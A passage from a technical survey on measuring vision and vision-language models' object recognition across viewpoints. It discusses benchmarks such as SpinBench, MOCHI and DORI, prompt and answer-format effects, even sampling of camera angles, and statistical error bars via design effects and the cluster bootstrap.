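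People who see a picture only briefly also make different mistakes from networks. Most people who saw a rotated jellyfish for 40 milliseconds misnamed it, while all five networks got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the networks used the fine pattern on the jellyfish, while the viewers had time to see only its overall shape and colour. A picture that people misname at a glance may therefore still be a fair test for a model.

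Whether people can identify the object in a picture also depends on the answers they can choose from. Ollikka and colleagues usually took the wrong option from another network's guesses, skipping any that a non-specialist might confuse with the right answer, such as a similar breed of dog. A jeep seen from below is much easier to tell from a harp than from a minivan. People might score below 98.9% if they had to name the object without being given options.

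Judging individual pictures takes more viewers than judging an average across pictures. Each group of twelve gave four answers per rotated picture. If nobody could recognise the object, the chance of all four guesses being correct would be 1/16, or about 6%. With eight viewers per picture, it would be about 0.4%.

Instead of testing people, researchers can ask them how much a view reveals. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *MVP-N*, did this for photographs of 44 retail products, many of which differ only in flavour. Up to 16 cameras at a time photographed each product as it stood or lay on a table, including from the top and bottom. Annotators then gave each view one of three labels:

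- *sufficiently informative*: the view is enough to identify the product;
- *less informative*: it shows part of what sets the product apart, so an answer would be uncertain;
- *uninformative*: it shows nothing that sets the product apart.

Wang and colleagues discarded the less informative views. Three more people judged the rest, and views with any disagreement were removed. The final dataset has about 16,000 views, 360 for each product.

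With such labels, a researcher can count failures on informative views separately from those on uninformative ones, where an error is excusable. But the labels apply to only one question. In MVP-N, the bottom of a juice carton is uninformative because it doesn't show the flavour, though it may be enough to identify the object as a carton. The annotators also ignored the text on the packaging, so a model that reads the flavour from small print could correctly identify a product from a view labelled uninformative.

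Dropping the doubtful views makes the two groups easy to compare, but it removes the borderline cases that a shop's camera would often capture. Wang and colleagues also fixed the test set at 40 informative and 120 uninformative views per product, so the proportions don't show how often a random view of a product is uninformative.

### What the model may have seen before

A model may also recognise an object because its training data included that exact object. Much of the material in viewpoint tests is public. Ibrahim and colleagues used 3D Warehouse, while *PUG*, Abbas and Deny, and Ollikka and colleagues took 3D models from Sketchfab. ImageNet's test photographs came from the web. Developers who collect billions of images from the internet may have included some of this material without knowing it.

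Prior exposure to the test objects could bias a result in either direction. A page that offers a 3D model for download usually shows it upright and from a flattering angle. Training on such previews would raise a model's score on ordinary views more than on unusual ones and exaggerate the effect of viewpoint. Training on renderings from all sides would understate it. This second bias can be strong. After Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on unusual poses of a set of objects, it recognised those objects in most random poses but still failed on most pictures of new objects.

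Performance on a new object also depends on the poses in which the model has seen other objects of the same category. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which half the categories appeared in varied poses and the rest only in the standard pose. For the standard-pose categories, they report an average gap of about 60 points when the pose changed at test time, compared with 50 when no category had varied in training. Perhaps the models had learned to associate odd poses with the categories that had varied. A model that has seen thousands of cars from above but few kettles from that angle may fail in the same way, and average accuracy over all categories would not reveal this.

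When the training data are public, a researcher can search them for the test objects. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one such model, a version of CLIP trained on two billion pictures from LAION, an open collection of web images. For most commercial models this is impossible, and the best remaining option is to test objects that nobody has published. Suppose a model scores as follows:

| | Ordinary views | Unusual views | Drop |
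|---|---|---|---|
| Public 3D models | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| New 3D models | 93% | 70% | 23 points |

The scores on ordinary views are nearly equal, so the new objects are not much harder in general. The 18-point difference between the drops on unusual views suggests that training on the public 3D models has hidden most of the viewpoint problem. It could also mean that the new 3D models have poorly made undersides, which the researcher can check by showing both sets to people. New pictures of old objects are a weaker safeguard, because the vision model may have already learned those objects from other angles.

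### A checklist

Before attributing a failure to viewpoint, a researcher should:

1. Test the same objects at an ordinary viewpoint and report that accuracy next to the drop.
2. Measure how large the object is in each picture and how much of it is hidden, and compare viewpoints at similar values.
3. Change size, position and lighting one at a time, over at least the range that occurs in the viewpoint test.
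4. Repeat the viewpoint test on a plain and a natural background.
5. When using descriptive labels, compare error rates with and without the label inside each category, and read the label's definition first.
6. Let several people answer the same question as the model, with the same options and no time limit, and report the pictures they get wrong separately.
7. Inspect views at which a turn of a few degrees changes the answer, since the object may be edge-on or briefly hidden.
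8. Repeat the test on unpublished objects and compare the drops.

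## What the model is asked to do

The result of a viewpoint test also depends on what the model is asked to do. A researcher can show a model two photographs of a car and ask it to name the object, judge whether both show the same car, find the left headlight from the first photograph in the second, or report which way the car faces. A model can do very well on one of these tasks and no better than guessing on another.

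Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, asked 43 vision-language models 2,739 questions, some of them about 20 cars photographed from all the way round. They scored the answers with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing gives a κ of 0 and perfect answers give 1. With two options, a κ of 0.5 means 75% correct. The models in this table are from 2025, and GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy in the test:

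| | Which of four pictures shows a different car? | Which view is from the back? | Which view is from the left or right? | Which way did the car turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| People | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always found the odd car, but it was right only about 51% of the time about whether a car had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. (The chart labels that column "cat_rotation", presumably a misprint, since the benchmark has no cats.)

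The first question may be easier partly because the cars differ in colour as well as shape, so a model could pick the odd one out without working out how the views relate. The last question defines clockwise as seen from above, so a model has to detect the turn and then describe it as it would look from above, where there is no camera. Small images probably don't explain the errors, because the open models that Zhang and colleagues retested on images with nearly ten times as many pixels did no better overall.

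### Ignoring the viewpoint or reporting it

Features that are the same in every view of an object are *invariant* to viewpoint. A model can use them to name the object but not to tell which way it faces. If the object faced each of four directions equally often, any rule for predicting the direction from these features alone would be right 25% of the time.

Features are *equivariant* if they change in a regular way as the object turns. They can support both naming an object and estimating its orientation, since a classifier can ignore the part that varies with the angle while another readout uses it. A high naming score therefore doesn't show whether a model retains information about orientation.

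In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people see two block figures and decide whether the second is the first one rotated or its mirror image. They tested four families of models: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on category labels. For each version of the task, they made 20,000 pairs of pictures and trained a small classifier to make the same decision using the features from each layer of each model.

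When the two views differed only in azimuth, every model did better than chance at some layer. The middle layers usually did best, and most models other than DINOv3 lost the information towards the last layer. When elevation could also differ freely, only the largest DINOv3 model tested succeeded, and only around layer 18. Probing only the last layer can therefore miss information present in earlier layers.

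Passing this test doesn't prove that a model encodes orientation. Mason and colleagues argue that a completely rotation-invariant representation would be unsuitable for the task, but such a representation could still distinguish an object from its mirror image, as one might tell a left shoe from a right shoe without noting where it points. When they turned one figure through a full circle, the two main dimensions of the features at layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 traced a smooth loop that followed the angle, which is better evidence that these models encode orientation.

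### Judging whether two views show the same object

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MOCHI, the main test of this ability, which has more than 2,000 sets of three images. In each set, two images show the same object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object. People and models have to pick the odd one out, which they can do without knowing what the objects are called.

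The images come from four sources:

- colour photographs of familiar objects and invented shapes on white;
- greyscale animals, chairs, planes and faces on random backgrounds;
- everyday objects rendered without surface textures, with both objects in a set from the same category;
- abstract shapes generated by a program.

The renderings have no texture, so a model cannot match objects by their paint, as it might with the cars in SpinBench. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by making the two objects more alike or the two views of one object more different.

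More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. Some of them did a variant in which they chose the one of two images that matched a sample. To combine the two tasks, Bonnen and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%, the same correction as in κ. On that scale, people scored 78%, the best model, DINOv2-Giant, scored 44%, the CLIP models scored between 23% and 33%, and MAE was at chance. In a choice among three images, the scores for people and DINOv2-Giant correspond to 85% and 63% correct.

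The models in this test don't answer questions, so Bonnen and colleagues had to derive a choice from the models' features. They trained a simple classifier on other image sets of the same kind to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. This gave higher scores than measuring the distance between the features directly. They note that their methods may suit DINOv2 better than MAE, so MAE's result doesn't prove that it lacks the information needed for the task.

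A newer kind of model has since reached human accuracy. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tests VGGT, a network trained to predict camera positions and depth from sets of pictures of the same scene. VGGT processes two pictures together and estimates how reliable its depth prediction is at each pixel. Its confidence should be low if the pictures show different objects, because few points correspond. Without training VGGT on the task, the researchers ran every pair in a set through the model and took the image whose pairings had the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

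VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance across the 21 conditions. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5%, compared with 40% in 2024. These two scores don't show a decline, because the later study compared the model's features directly instead of training a classifier, and it averaged over conditions instead of trials.

VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage, so DINOv2's features must contain much of the information needed for the task. DINOv2's low score shows that comparing a single summary of each picture doesn't extract that information. VGGT also shows that a model can match objects without naming them, since it outputs only camera positions and depth.

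### Finding matching parts

In a stricter test, the model must find the patch in a second picture that shows the same physical point as a patch in the first. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) describes such a test, which compares the models' features for small patches without further training. Every model got worse as the change in viewpoint grew. DINOv2 did best, but even its accuracy was very low for large changes.

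In December 2025, Lilova and colleagues published a related test on MVImgNet's handheld videos. It scores whether a model assigns the right object label to each patch, which is easier than finding the exact part:

1. From each video, they chose the frames closest to 0° (the first frame), 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° and 90°.
2. They stored patch features from some of these angles in a memory, each with a label for one of 15 object categories or the background.
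3. For each patch in a picture from another angle, they found the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their labels.
4. They compared the resulting outline with the correct one, dividing the area the two share by the area that either covers. The average over all categories is the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), with 1 as a perfect score.

The easy level stores views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, so no test view is more than 15° from a stored one. The medium level stores three angles and the hard level only 0° and 90°. The extreme level stores only 0° and tests angles up to 90°:

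| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Drop, easy to extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.773 | 0.036 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.686 | 0.096 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.035 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.054 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.462 | 0.205 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.506 | 0.147 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.551 | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.083 |

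DINOv3 came first at every level. The harder levels store fewer views and also test larger angles, so their scores don't show the effect of angle alone. A separate analysis isolates it by storing only the 0° views and scoring each angle separately. Scores generally fell most over the first steps and then levelled off. DINOv3 never lost more than about 2% of its 0° score from one 15° step to the next. TIPS lost 11% between 15° and 30°, the only loss above the 10% that Lilova and colleagues had set as a breaking point.

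SigLIP 2 scores lowest at every level except the extreme one, although a larger version of it was among the best models at naming the objects in ObjectNet's photographs. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differ in size, but it suggests that naming scores are an unreliable basis for choosing a model to locate objects or their parts.

Even DINOv3's small drop doesn't show that it can match parts, because if it matches a toy cat's ear to the cat's tail, the label "toy cat" is still correct. The background counts as one of the 16 classes, and all the models label it well. The ranking changes for thin objects, and DINOv3 was among the worst models on coat racks and guitar stands at the extreme level. Some of the reference outlines are also wrong, particularly for beds, where they leave out headboards or include shadows.

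### Reporting which way an object faces

*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) presents DORI, the largest of these question sets. The March 2026 version has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images from 14 sources, 37% of them real and 63% simulated. Its seven tasks cover the direction an object faces, rotation about one or more axes, the orientation of objects relative to each other or the viewer, and whether an object is in its usual position.

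Each task has a coarse and a granular version. For example, the coarse version might be to detect whether an object has rotated between two pictures, and the granular version to estimate by how many degrees. A box marks the object, which makes the model less likely to choose the wrong one in a crowded scene.

The best average scores among 24 models were 54.2% on coarse questions and 45.0% on granular ones, where guessing would give 25.7% and 16.5%. Two of the newest models, GPT-5-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, scored 42.9% and 42.0% on the granular questions. Scores differed greatly between tasks. Qwen3-32B, an open model, chose the correct facing direction on 61.1% of coarse questions, where guessing would give 20.2%. On granular questions about rotation around several axes, it scored 8.6%, barely above the 6.6% expected from guessing.

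Models did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. Tasnim and colleagues suggest that the models rely on cues such as faces instead of working out the geometry. A face is a legitimate clue to which way a person is looking, but success with people doesn't show that a model can tell which way a cupboard faces.

Some scores are too low to reflect perception alone. On coarse questions about an object's usual position, Qwen3-32B scored 7.0%, while guessing would give 34.8%, so it must have systematically favoured wrong options. GPT-4o had the highest granular score, 45.0%, but its coarse score of 19.0% is also below chance. A problem with the answer format or a reporting error seems a more likely cause than poor geometric reasoning, which Tasnim and colleagues infer from its low coarse ranking, because GPT-4o led on the harder granular questions.

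### Inferring a side that the picture doesn't show

*Seeing the Other Side* (Takenaka and Yanaka, 2026) asks models whether two images show the same object from opposite viewpoints. The front and back of an object share few visible surfaces, so matching patches between the images helps little. But a distant object's outline is mirrored in the opposite view, and its colour is often the same on both sides. A model could therefore use outline and colour as shortcuts, without inferring what the hidden side looks like.

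In the other task, the model is given a reference image labelled with its viewpoint and must identify the viewpoint of a second image. In the control, it gets the same question without the reference image. Both open and commercial models did far worse than people. The best commercial models still got many answers right in the control, which suggests that they often didn't need the reference.

The control is useful because the reference can explain only the difference between the two scores. If a model is right 80% of the time with the reference and 65% without it, the reference accounts for a net gain of 15 points, so the 80% alone is weak evidence that the model compares views. The model may get other answers right because it knows that cars have number plates and red lights at the back, which is enough to recognise a rear view without a reference. It may also habitually answer "front" in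 a dataset where most pictures show the front. Shuffling the images between questions would distinguish these cases, because it would lower the score of a model that relies on knowledge about cars but not of one that habitually answers "front".

### Combining views of a scene

Some benchmarks described as "multi-view", such as All-Angles Bench and *OneScene-Bench* (2026), test whether a model can answer questions that require combining several views of a scene, rather than whether it can recognise an object from different viewpoints. One *OneScene-Bench* task is to count the objects of a given kind across two pictures without counting any twice. Another is to decide whether the two pictures are consistent or something has appeared, disappeared or changed.

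If one picture shows three chairs, the other shows four, and two chairs appear in both, the correct count is five. A model that answers "seven" may have recognised every chair from both viewpoints and only failed to work out which chairs appeared in both pictures. A model could also answer "five" by luck after missing a chair in each picture. Neither answer shows how well the model recognises a chair from an unusual angle.

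*Beyond Recognition* (2025) distinguishes three skills: understanding a scene, reasoning about positions within it, and taking another person's perspective, for example by judging whether an object is on that person's left or right. The third skill matters for a robot handing someone a cup, but a robot that lacks it may still recognise the cup.

### Errors that come from the question

A vision-language model has to understand the question, look at the picture, reason about it and choose an answer in the expected form. An error at any of these stages lowers the score.

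**Reference frames.** Zhang and colleagues showed models two pictures of a person turning their head and asked which way the person had turned, once from the viewer's perspective and once from the person's. The correct answers are opposite, because the person's right is the viewer's left. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a κ of 0.94 for the viewer's perspective and −0.66 for the person's, or about 97% and 17% correct. It evidently detected the turn but usually gave the viewer's direction even when asked for the person's. GPT-5's scores were more balanced, at 0.63 and 0.55.

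People also found these questions confusing, with agreement of κ = 0.25 for the viewer's perspective and 0.61 for the person's own. Both humans and models can therefore lose points on left-right questions without misreading the picture, even when the question specifies the perspective.

To separate errors in reading a picture from errors in reasoning about it, Zhang and colleagues asked models how a scene would look from another side, with and without a sentence stating where the objects were. For the view from the back, GPT-4o's κ was 0.35 without the sentence and 1.00 with it, so its errors came mainly from reading the picture. For views from the left or right, GPT-4o stayed at chance either way (−0.06 and −0.12), so its reasoning failed even when the prompt stated where the objects were.

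The perfect score may overstate GPT-4o's spatial ability, because a view from the back swaps "in front" and "behind", and a model could learn to swap the words. Four small models were right less than 10% of the time on these questions. Each question had two options, so these models nearly always repeated the order in the sentence instead of reversing it.

A model that tends to answer "left" regardless of the image will be right about half the time on balanced left-or-right questions. Reversing the question reveals this bias. If a model names the mug when asked which object is on the left, it should name the other object when asked which is on the right. Zhang and colleagues call a model consistent on such a pair if it gets both questions right or both wrong. Independent guesses between two options would be consistent on half the pairs. GPT-5 was consistent on 97.1% of pairs and SpaceThinker-3B,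 a small model specialised in spatial questions, on 11.1%. Because SpaceThinker's score is far below chance, it suggests that the model mostly gave the same answer to both questions.

A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always confuses left and right. Tasnim and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers, which can reveal whether a model favours option A but not whether it favours the word "left".

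Every DORI question includes the option "Cannot be determined". This is the right answer for a ball, but a model that chooses it too often will get questions about a chair wrong. The other options affect scores even more. To compare models with people, Tasnim and colleagues gave 14 experts 700 questions with only three options: the correct answer, "Cannot be determined" and one random wrong answer. People scored up to 92%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68.2% on the granular questions in this comparison, apparently with the same three options, and 33.0% in the main test.

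Guessing is easier with three options, but that explains only part of the difference, because the model's score still rose from about 0.20 to 0.52 after correcting for chance. A random wrong answer is probably easier to rule out than a full list of neighbouring angles. The human score of 92% is therefore comparable with the model's 68.2%, but not with the 42% to 45% that the best models scored in the main test.

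DORI's standard prompts define the terms, give step-by-step instructions and include worked examples. Tasnim and colleagues tested eight models without these aids. LLaVA-v1.6-13B fell to almost zero on granular questions about facing direction, where guessing would score 19.8%, probably because it stopped giving answers in a usable form. DeepSeek-7B-Chat fell to 1.0% on coarse questions about rotation around several axes but rose from 20.2% to 49.6% on whether objects face the same way. No single wording suits every model, so a small difference between two models under one prompt may disappear under another.

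After training on 27,000 DORI questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved by 37 to 43 points on DORI questions it hadn't seen. On six of eight tasks from other benchmarks, it gained about 1 to 6 points. It gained 12 and 27 points on the other two, so it probably learned something general about orientation. But much of the improvement on DORI may come from familiarity with its wording, answer options and image sources.

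## Computing a score and its uncertainty

A test produces a table of answers with a row for each object and a column for each viewpoint. Researchers can turn this table into a single score in several ways, and these can rank the same two models differently. The score also depends on which viewpoints the researchers sampled, and it is usually less precise than one would expect from the number of pictures.

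### The main scores

Let s_ij be 1 if the model names object i correctly from viewpoint j and 0 otherwise. With N objects and M viewpoints, the usual scores are:

```
mean accuracy          = (1/NM) · Σ_i Σ_j s_ij
accuracy at view j     = (1/N) · Σ_i s_ij
worst view per object  = (1/N) · Σ_i (smallest s_ij of object i)
absolute drop          = accuracy on ordinary views − accuracy on unusual views
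relative drop          = absolute drop / accuracy on ordinary views
agreement              = share of pairs of views of one object that get
                         the same answer, averaged over objects
```

Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Object | Front | Side | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | mug | mug | plate | plate |
| Chair | chair | chair | chair | chair |
| Kettle | lamp | lamp | lamp | lamp |

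Mean accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is 67% from the front and side and 33% from above and below, an absolute drop of 33 points and a relative drop of 50%. The chair is the only object the model recognises from all four views, so the worst-view score is 33%. Agreement is 78%, because the model gives the same answer for the mug in two of its six pairs of views and for each of the other objects in all six.

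Mean accuracy doesn't show how errors are spread across objects and angles. A model that recognises every object from half the angles gets the same 50% as one that recognises half the objects from every angle. Accuracy at each angle shows the difference, provided that "front" means the same thing for every object. But it doesn't show whether the same objects fail at each angle. If a model scores 70% from the front and 70% from above, it may recognise as many as 70% of the objects from both angles or as few as 40%.

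The worst-view score suits uses in which a single failure is serious. However, it falls as researchers add views, even if the model stays the same. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each picture would recognise 54% of objects in every view if there were 12 views, but 0.6% if there were 100. Worst-view scores should therefore be compared only between tests that use the same set of views.

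Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, the probe on MAE lost fewer percentage points than the one on CLIP but a larger share of its correct answers. Reporting both accuracies lets readers calculate either drop.

Agreement means little unless accuracy is reported with it, since the kettle gets a perfect agreement score. The instability score measures something similar, using internal features instead of answers. Many vision-language models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer differently when asked twice about the same picture. A fair baseline for agreement across views is how often the model gives the same answer when shown an identical picture. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking language models each question several times and averaging the scores. He advises against lowering the randomness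 setting to get steadier results, because that can change the model's behaviour.

### How the choice of views changes the mean

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the camera is less than 60° above the horizontal and 30% of the time when it is higher. If a researcher draws elevations evenly from 0° to 90°, a third of the views are above 60°. But circles of equal elevation shrink towards the top of a globe, so the cap above 60° covers only 1 − sin 60°, or 13.4%, of the upper hemisphere. The same model therefore gets two different means:

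```
even in elevation:         2/3 × 90%   + 1/3 × 30%   = 70%
even over the hemisphere:  0.866 × 90% + 0.134 × 30% = 82%
```

Earth scientists have the same problem with grids of latitude and longitude, whose points crowd together near the poles. *Measurement of areas on a sphere using Fibonacci and latitude-longitude lattices* (González, 2009) describes the usual remedy, which is to weight each point by the cosine of its latitude. With renderings at elevations of 5°, 15° and so on up to 85°, the three highest elevations then receive 13.4% of the total weight, and the mean rises from 70% to 82%.

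A researcher can also sample evenly from the start. For random views, González's method is to draw the azimuth evenly from the full circle and set the elevation to arcsin(2X − 1), where X is a random number between 0 and 1. For the upper hemisphere alone, arcsin(X) does the same. For a fixed set of camera positions, he recommends the Fibonacci lattice, a spiral of 2N + 1 points:

```
elevation_i = arcsin( 2i / (2N + 1) )
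azimuth_i   = 360° · i / 1.618…,   for i = −N, …, N
```

Setting N to 50 gives 101 positions. Each represents nearly the same area, so they need no weights. When González used both layouts to measure areas on a sphere, the largest typical error was about 40% greater with the grid, even with its points weighted.

Even coverage isn't always the right choice. To predict how often a camera above a conveyor belt will fail, a researcher should weight each angle by how often that camera sees it. If a study publishes its accuracy at each angle, readers can apply their own weights.

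After spreading the camera positions evenly, one must still choose the in-plane rotation. Drawing yaw, pitch and roll evenly, as Alcorn and colleagues did, favours some orientations over others. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) warns that choosing a random axis and then a random angle between 0° and 180° is also uneven. About 17% of rotations would be smaller than 30°, compared with 0.75% if all orientations were equally likely.

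The correct method is to draw four numbers from a normal distribution and divide each by the square root of the sum of their squares. The results form a unit quaternion, a description of a rotation that 3D software can convert into a matrix.

### Right at least once

A test from 2022 shows how a score can suggest a preference for certain views without measuring it. Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022), in *Objaverse*, collected 818,000 3D models from Sketchfab and sorted about 47,000 of them into 1,156 categories, with paid workers checking the labels. They rendered each of the 47,000 in 12 random orientations on a plain background and had seven versions of CLIP choose among the categories. The table gives the share of pictures that each version named correctly and the share of objects that it named correctly in at least one of the 12 pictures:

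| CLIP version | Training data | Average over pictures (%) | Right at least once (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI, 400 million | 21.4 | 43.9 | 22.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 29.1 | 52.3 | 23.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 24.1 | 46.9 | 22.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 30.6 | 50.5 | 19.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 27.0 | 50.3 | 23.3 |
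| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 32.9 | 52.1 | 19.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 32.3 | 50.1 | 17.8 |

Deitke and colleagues treat "right at least once" as a stand-in for accuracy in the canonical pose. From the gap, they conclude that the models are strongly overfitted to standard views. But this score gives a model 12 chances per object. If each picture had an independent 30% chance of being right, the model would succeed at least once on

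1 − 0.7¹² = 98.6%

of the objects. The gap would be almost 69 points, even though no orientation was easier than any other.

When an object is shown in twelve random orientations, often none of them is an ordinary view either. If the orientations were spread evenly, each picture would have a 6.7% chance of showing the object within 30° of upright, and about 44% of objects would not appear that way in any of their twelve pictures.

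The real scores are close to 50%, not the 98.6% expected if results on different pictures of an object were independent. The ViT-L/14 trained on two billion pictures didn't recognise 48% of the objects in any picture, and it recognised the rest in 63% of their pictures on average (32.9 / 52.1). Some of the missed objects may be odd 3D models or belong to categories that are easy to confuse, which has little to do with orientation. The mixed results on the other objects show that turning an object often changes the answer, but they don't show that correct answers cluster around standard views. Rendering the same objects upright would test that directly.

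*Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) also compares random views with the best ones. It tests CLIP on ShapeNet, an older collection of 3D models, from 144 viewpoints (12 × 12). Accuracy averaged 26.8% at a random viewpoint and was 40.2 points higher at the best one. Taking the best of 144 views of each object is even more generous than taking the best of 12. However, ShapeNet's objects are aligned within each category, so the study could also map accuracy by viewpoint across all objects in a category. That map is better evidence of preferred views, because a viewpoint scores well only if CLIP recognises many objects from it.

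### How many independent pictures there are

The 10,000 pictures in ImageNet-V show only 100 objects, so they are not independent. All the pictures of one teapot share its shape, its texture and any mistake in its label, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. Neighbouring viewpoints also produce nearly identical pictures. The standard error for an accuracy of 50% is therefore larger than the √(0.25 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points, that independent pictures would give.

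Researchers who survey people in groups correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* applies it to students taught in the same seminar:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of pictures per object, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pictures of the same object. If ρ is 0, every picture counts in full. If it is 1, all the pictures of an object together count as one. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, ImageNet-V gives

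```
design effect    = 1 + 0.3 × 99     = 30.7
effective sample = 10,000 / 30.7    ≈ 326 pictures
standard error   = √(0.25 / 326)    ≈ 2.8 points
```

The 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% would then run from about 45% to 55%, instead of from 49% to 51%.

The Objaverse results suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable value for the correlation in ImageNet-V, though the true value may be higher or lower. The ViT-L/14 trained on two billion pictures has an accuracy of zero on 47.9% of the objects and averages 63% on the other 52.1%. The variance of accuracy between objects is therefore at least 0.521 × 0.479 × 0.63², or about 0.10. According to the design effect, that variance equals 0.329 × 0.671 × (1 + 11ρ) / 12, so the correlation ρ must be at least 0.40. The same calculation gives minimum values between 0.29 and 0.43 for the seven CLIP versions.

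Adding more pictures of the same objects barely helps. At a correlation of 0.3, ten pictures of each of 100 objects give as much information as 270 independent pictures, and adding more pictures of those objects can't raise this above 333 (100 / 0.3). Spreading the 10,000 pictures over 1,000 objects would make them equivalent to about 2,700 independent pictures and reduce the standard error to 1 point. ImageNet-V's effective sample may be smaller still because different objects can also resemble each other, and it includes four studio couches and three street signs.

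### Resampling whole objects

When every object has the same number of pictures, the correct standard error of mean accuracy is the standard deviation of the objects' average scores divided by √N, where N is the number of objects. Miller gives a formula for groups of unequal size. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, he found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating questions as independent.

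Scores such as the worst view or the relative drop have no equally simple formula. For these, a researcher can use the *cluster bootstrap*, which *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes for repeated blood tests on the same pigs. Applied to viewpoints, it works as follows:

1. Draw N objects at random from the N in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
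2. Keep all the pictures of each object drawn.
3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

Resampling individual pictures instead of whole objects would treat pictures of the same object as independent and make the interval far too narrow. Language model tests have the same problem when they contain several wordings of one question, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single wordings.

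Repeating an experiment doesn't replace this calculation. Zhao and colleagues ran their comparison of architectures on OOD-CV five times and reported the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the result varies between runs on the same photographs, but not how it would change with other photographs. Dong and colleagues ran the ViewFool search only once because it was so slow, and reported no error bars.

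### Comparing models on the same objects

When two models have seen the same objects, a researcher should subtract their accuracies object by object and calculate the standard error of the differences. Objects that are difficult for both models then cancel out. If the models' standard errors are SE_A and SE_B and their results have a correlation of r, the difference has a standard error of

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

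Suppose two models are tested on the same objects, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the correlation between the scores is 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the scores is then 2.8 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 4.0 points. A 6-point lead is therefore just over two standard errors if the calculation accounts for the shared objects, but only 1.5 if it ignores them.

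On ImageNet-V, MAE ViT-H scores 49.9% and Swin-L scores 47.4%. Under the same assumptions, this 2.5-point difference is less than one standard error, so testing on a different set of 100 objects could easily reverse the order.

Comparing many models raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs at the usual 5% significance level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. Among six real language models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it.

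Ranking all 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V would involve 780 pairwise comparisons, so only very large differences would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Choosing a few comparisons in advance is more practical. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of language models, and much of the same arithmetic applies to image classifiers.

### Why datasets disagree about transformers

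Sampling error can't explain every conflict between datasets. On OOD-CV, Zhao and colleagues found that a transformer was no more robust than a convolutional network. But on ImageNet-V, the best models are transformers, and Dong and colleagues conclude that this architecture is superior.

One is that ImageNet-V contains views selected against ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which could put similar networks at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues also ran the search against a transformer, ViT-B/16, and tested the same other models on both sets of views. Averaging their error rates by architecture gives:

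| Models tested | Views searched against ResNet-50 | Views searched against ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| Two transformers (DeiT-B and Swin-B) | 64.5% | 64.2% |

Selecting views against ResNet-50 seems to lower the scores of convolutional networks, but only by about 4 points. The transformers still score almost 14 points higher than the convolutional networks on views selected against a transformer.

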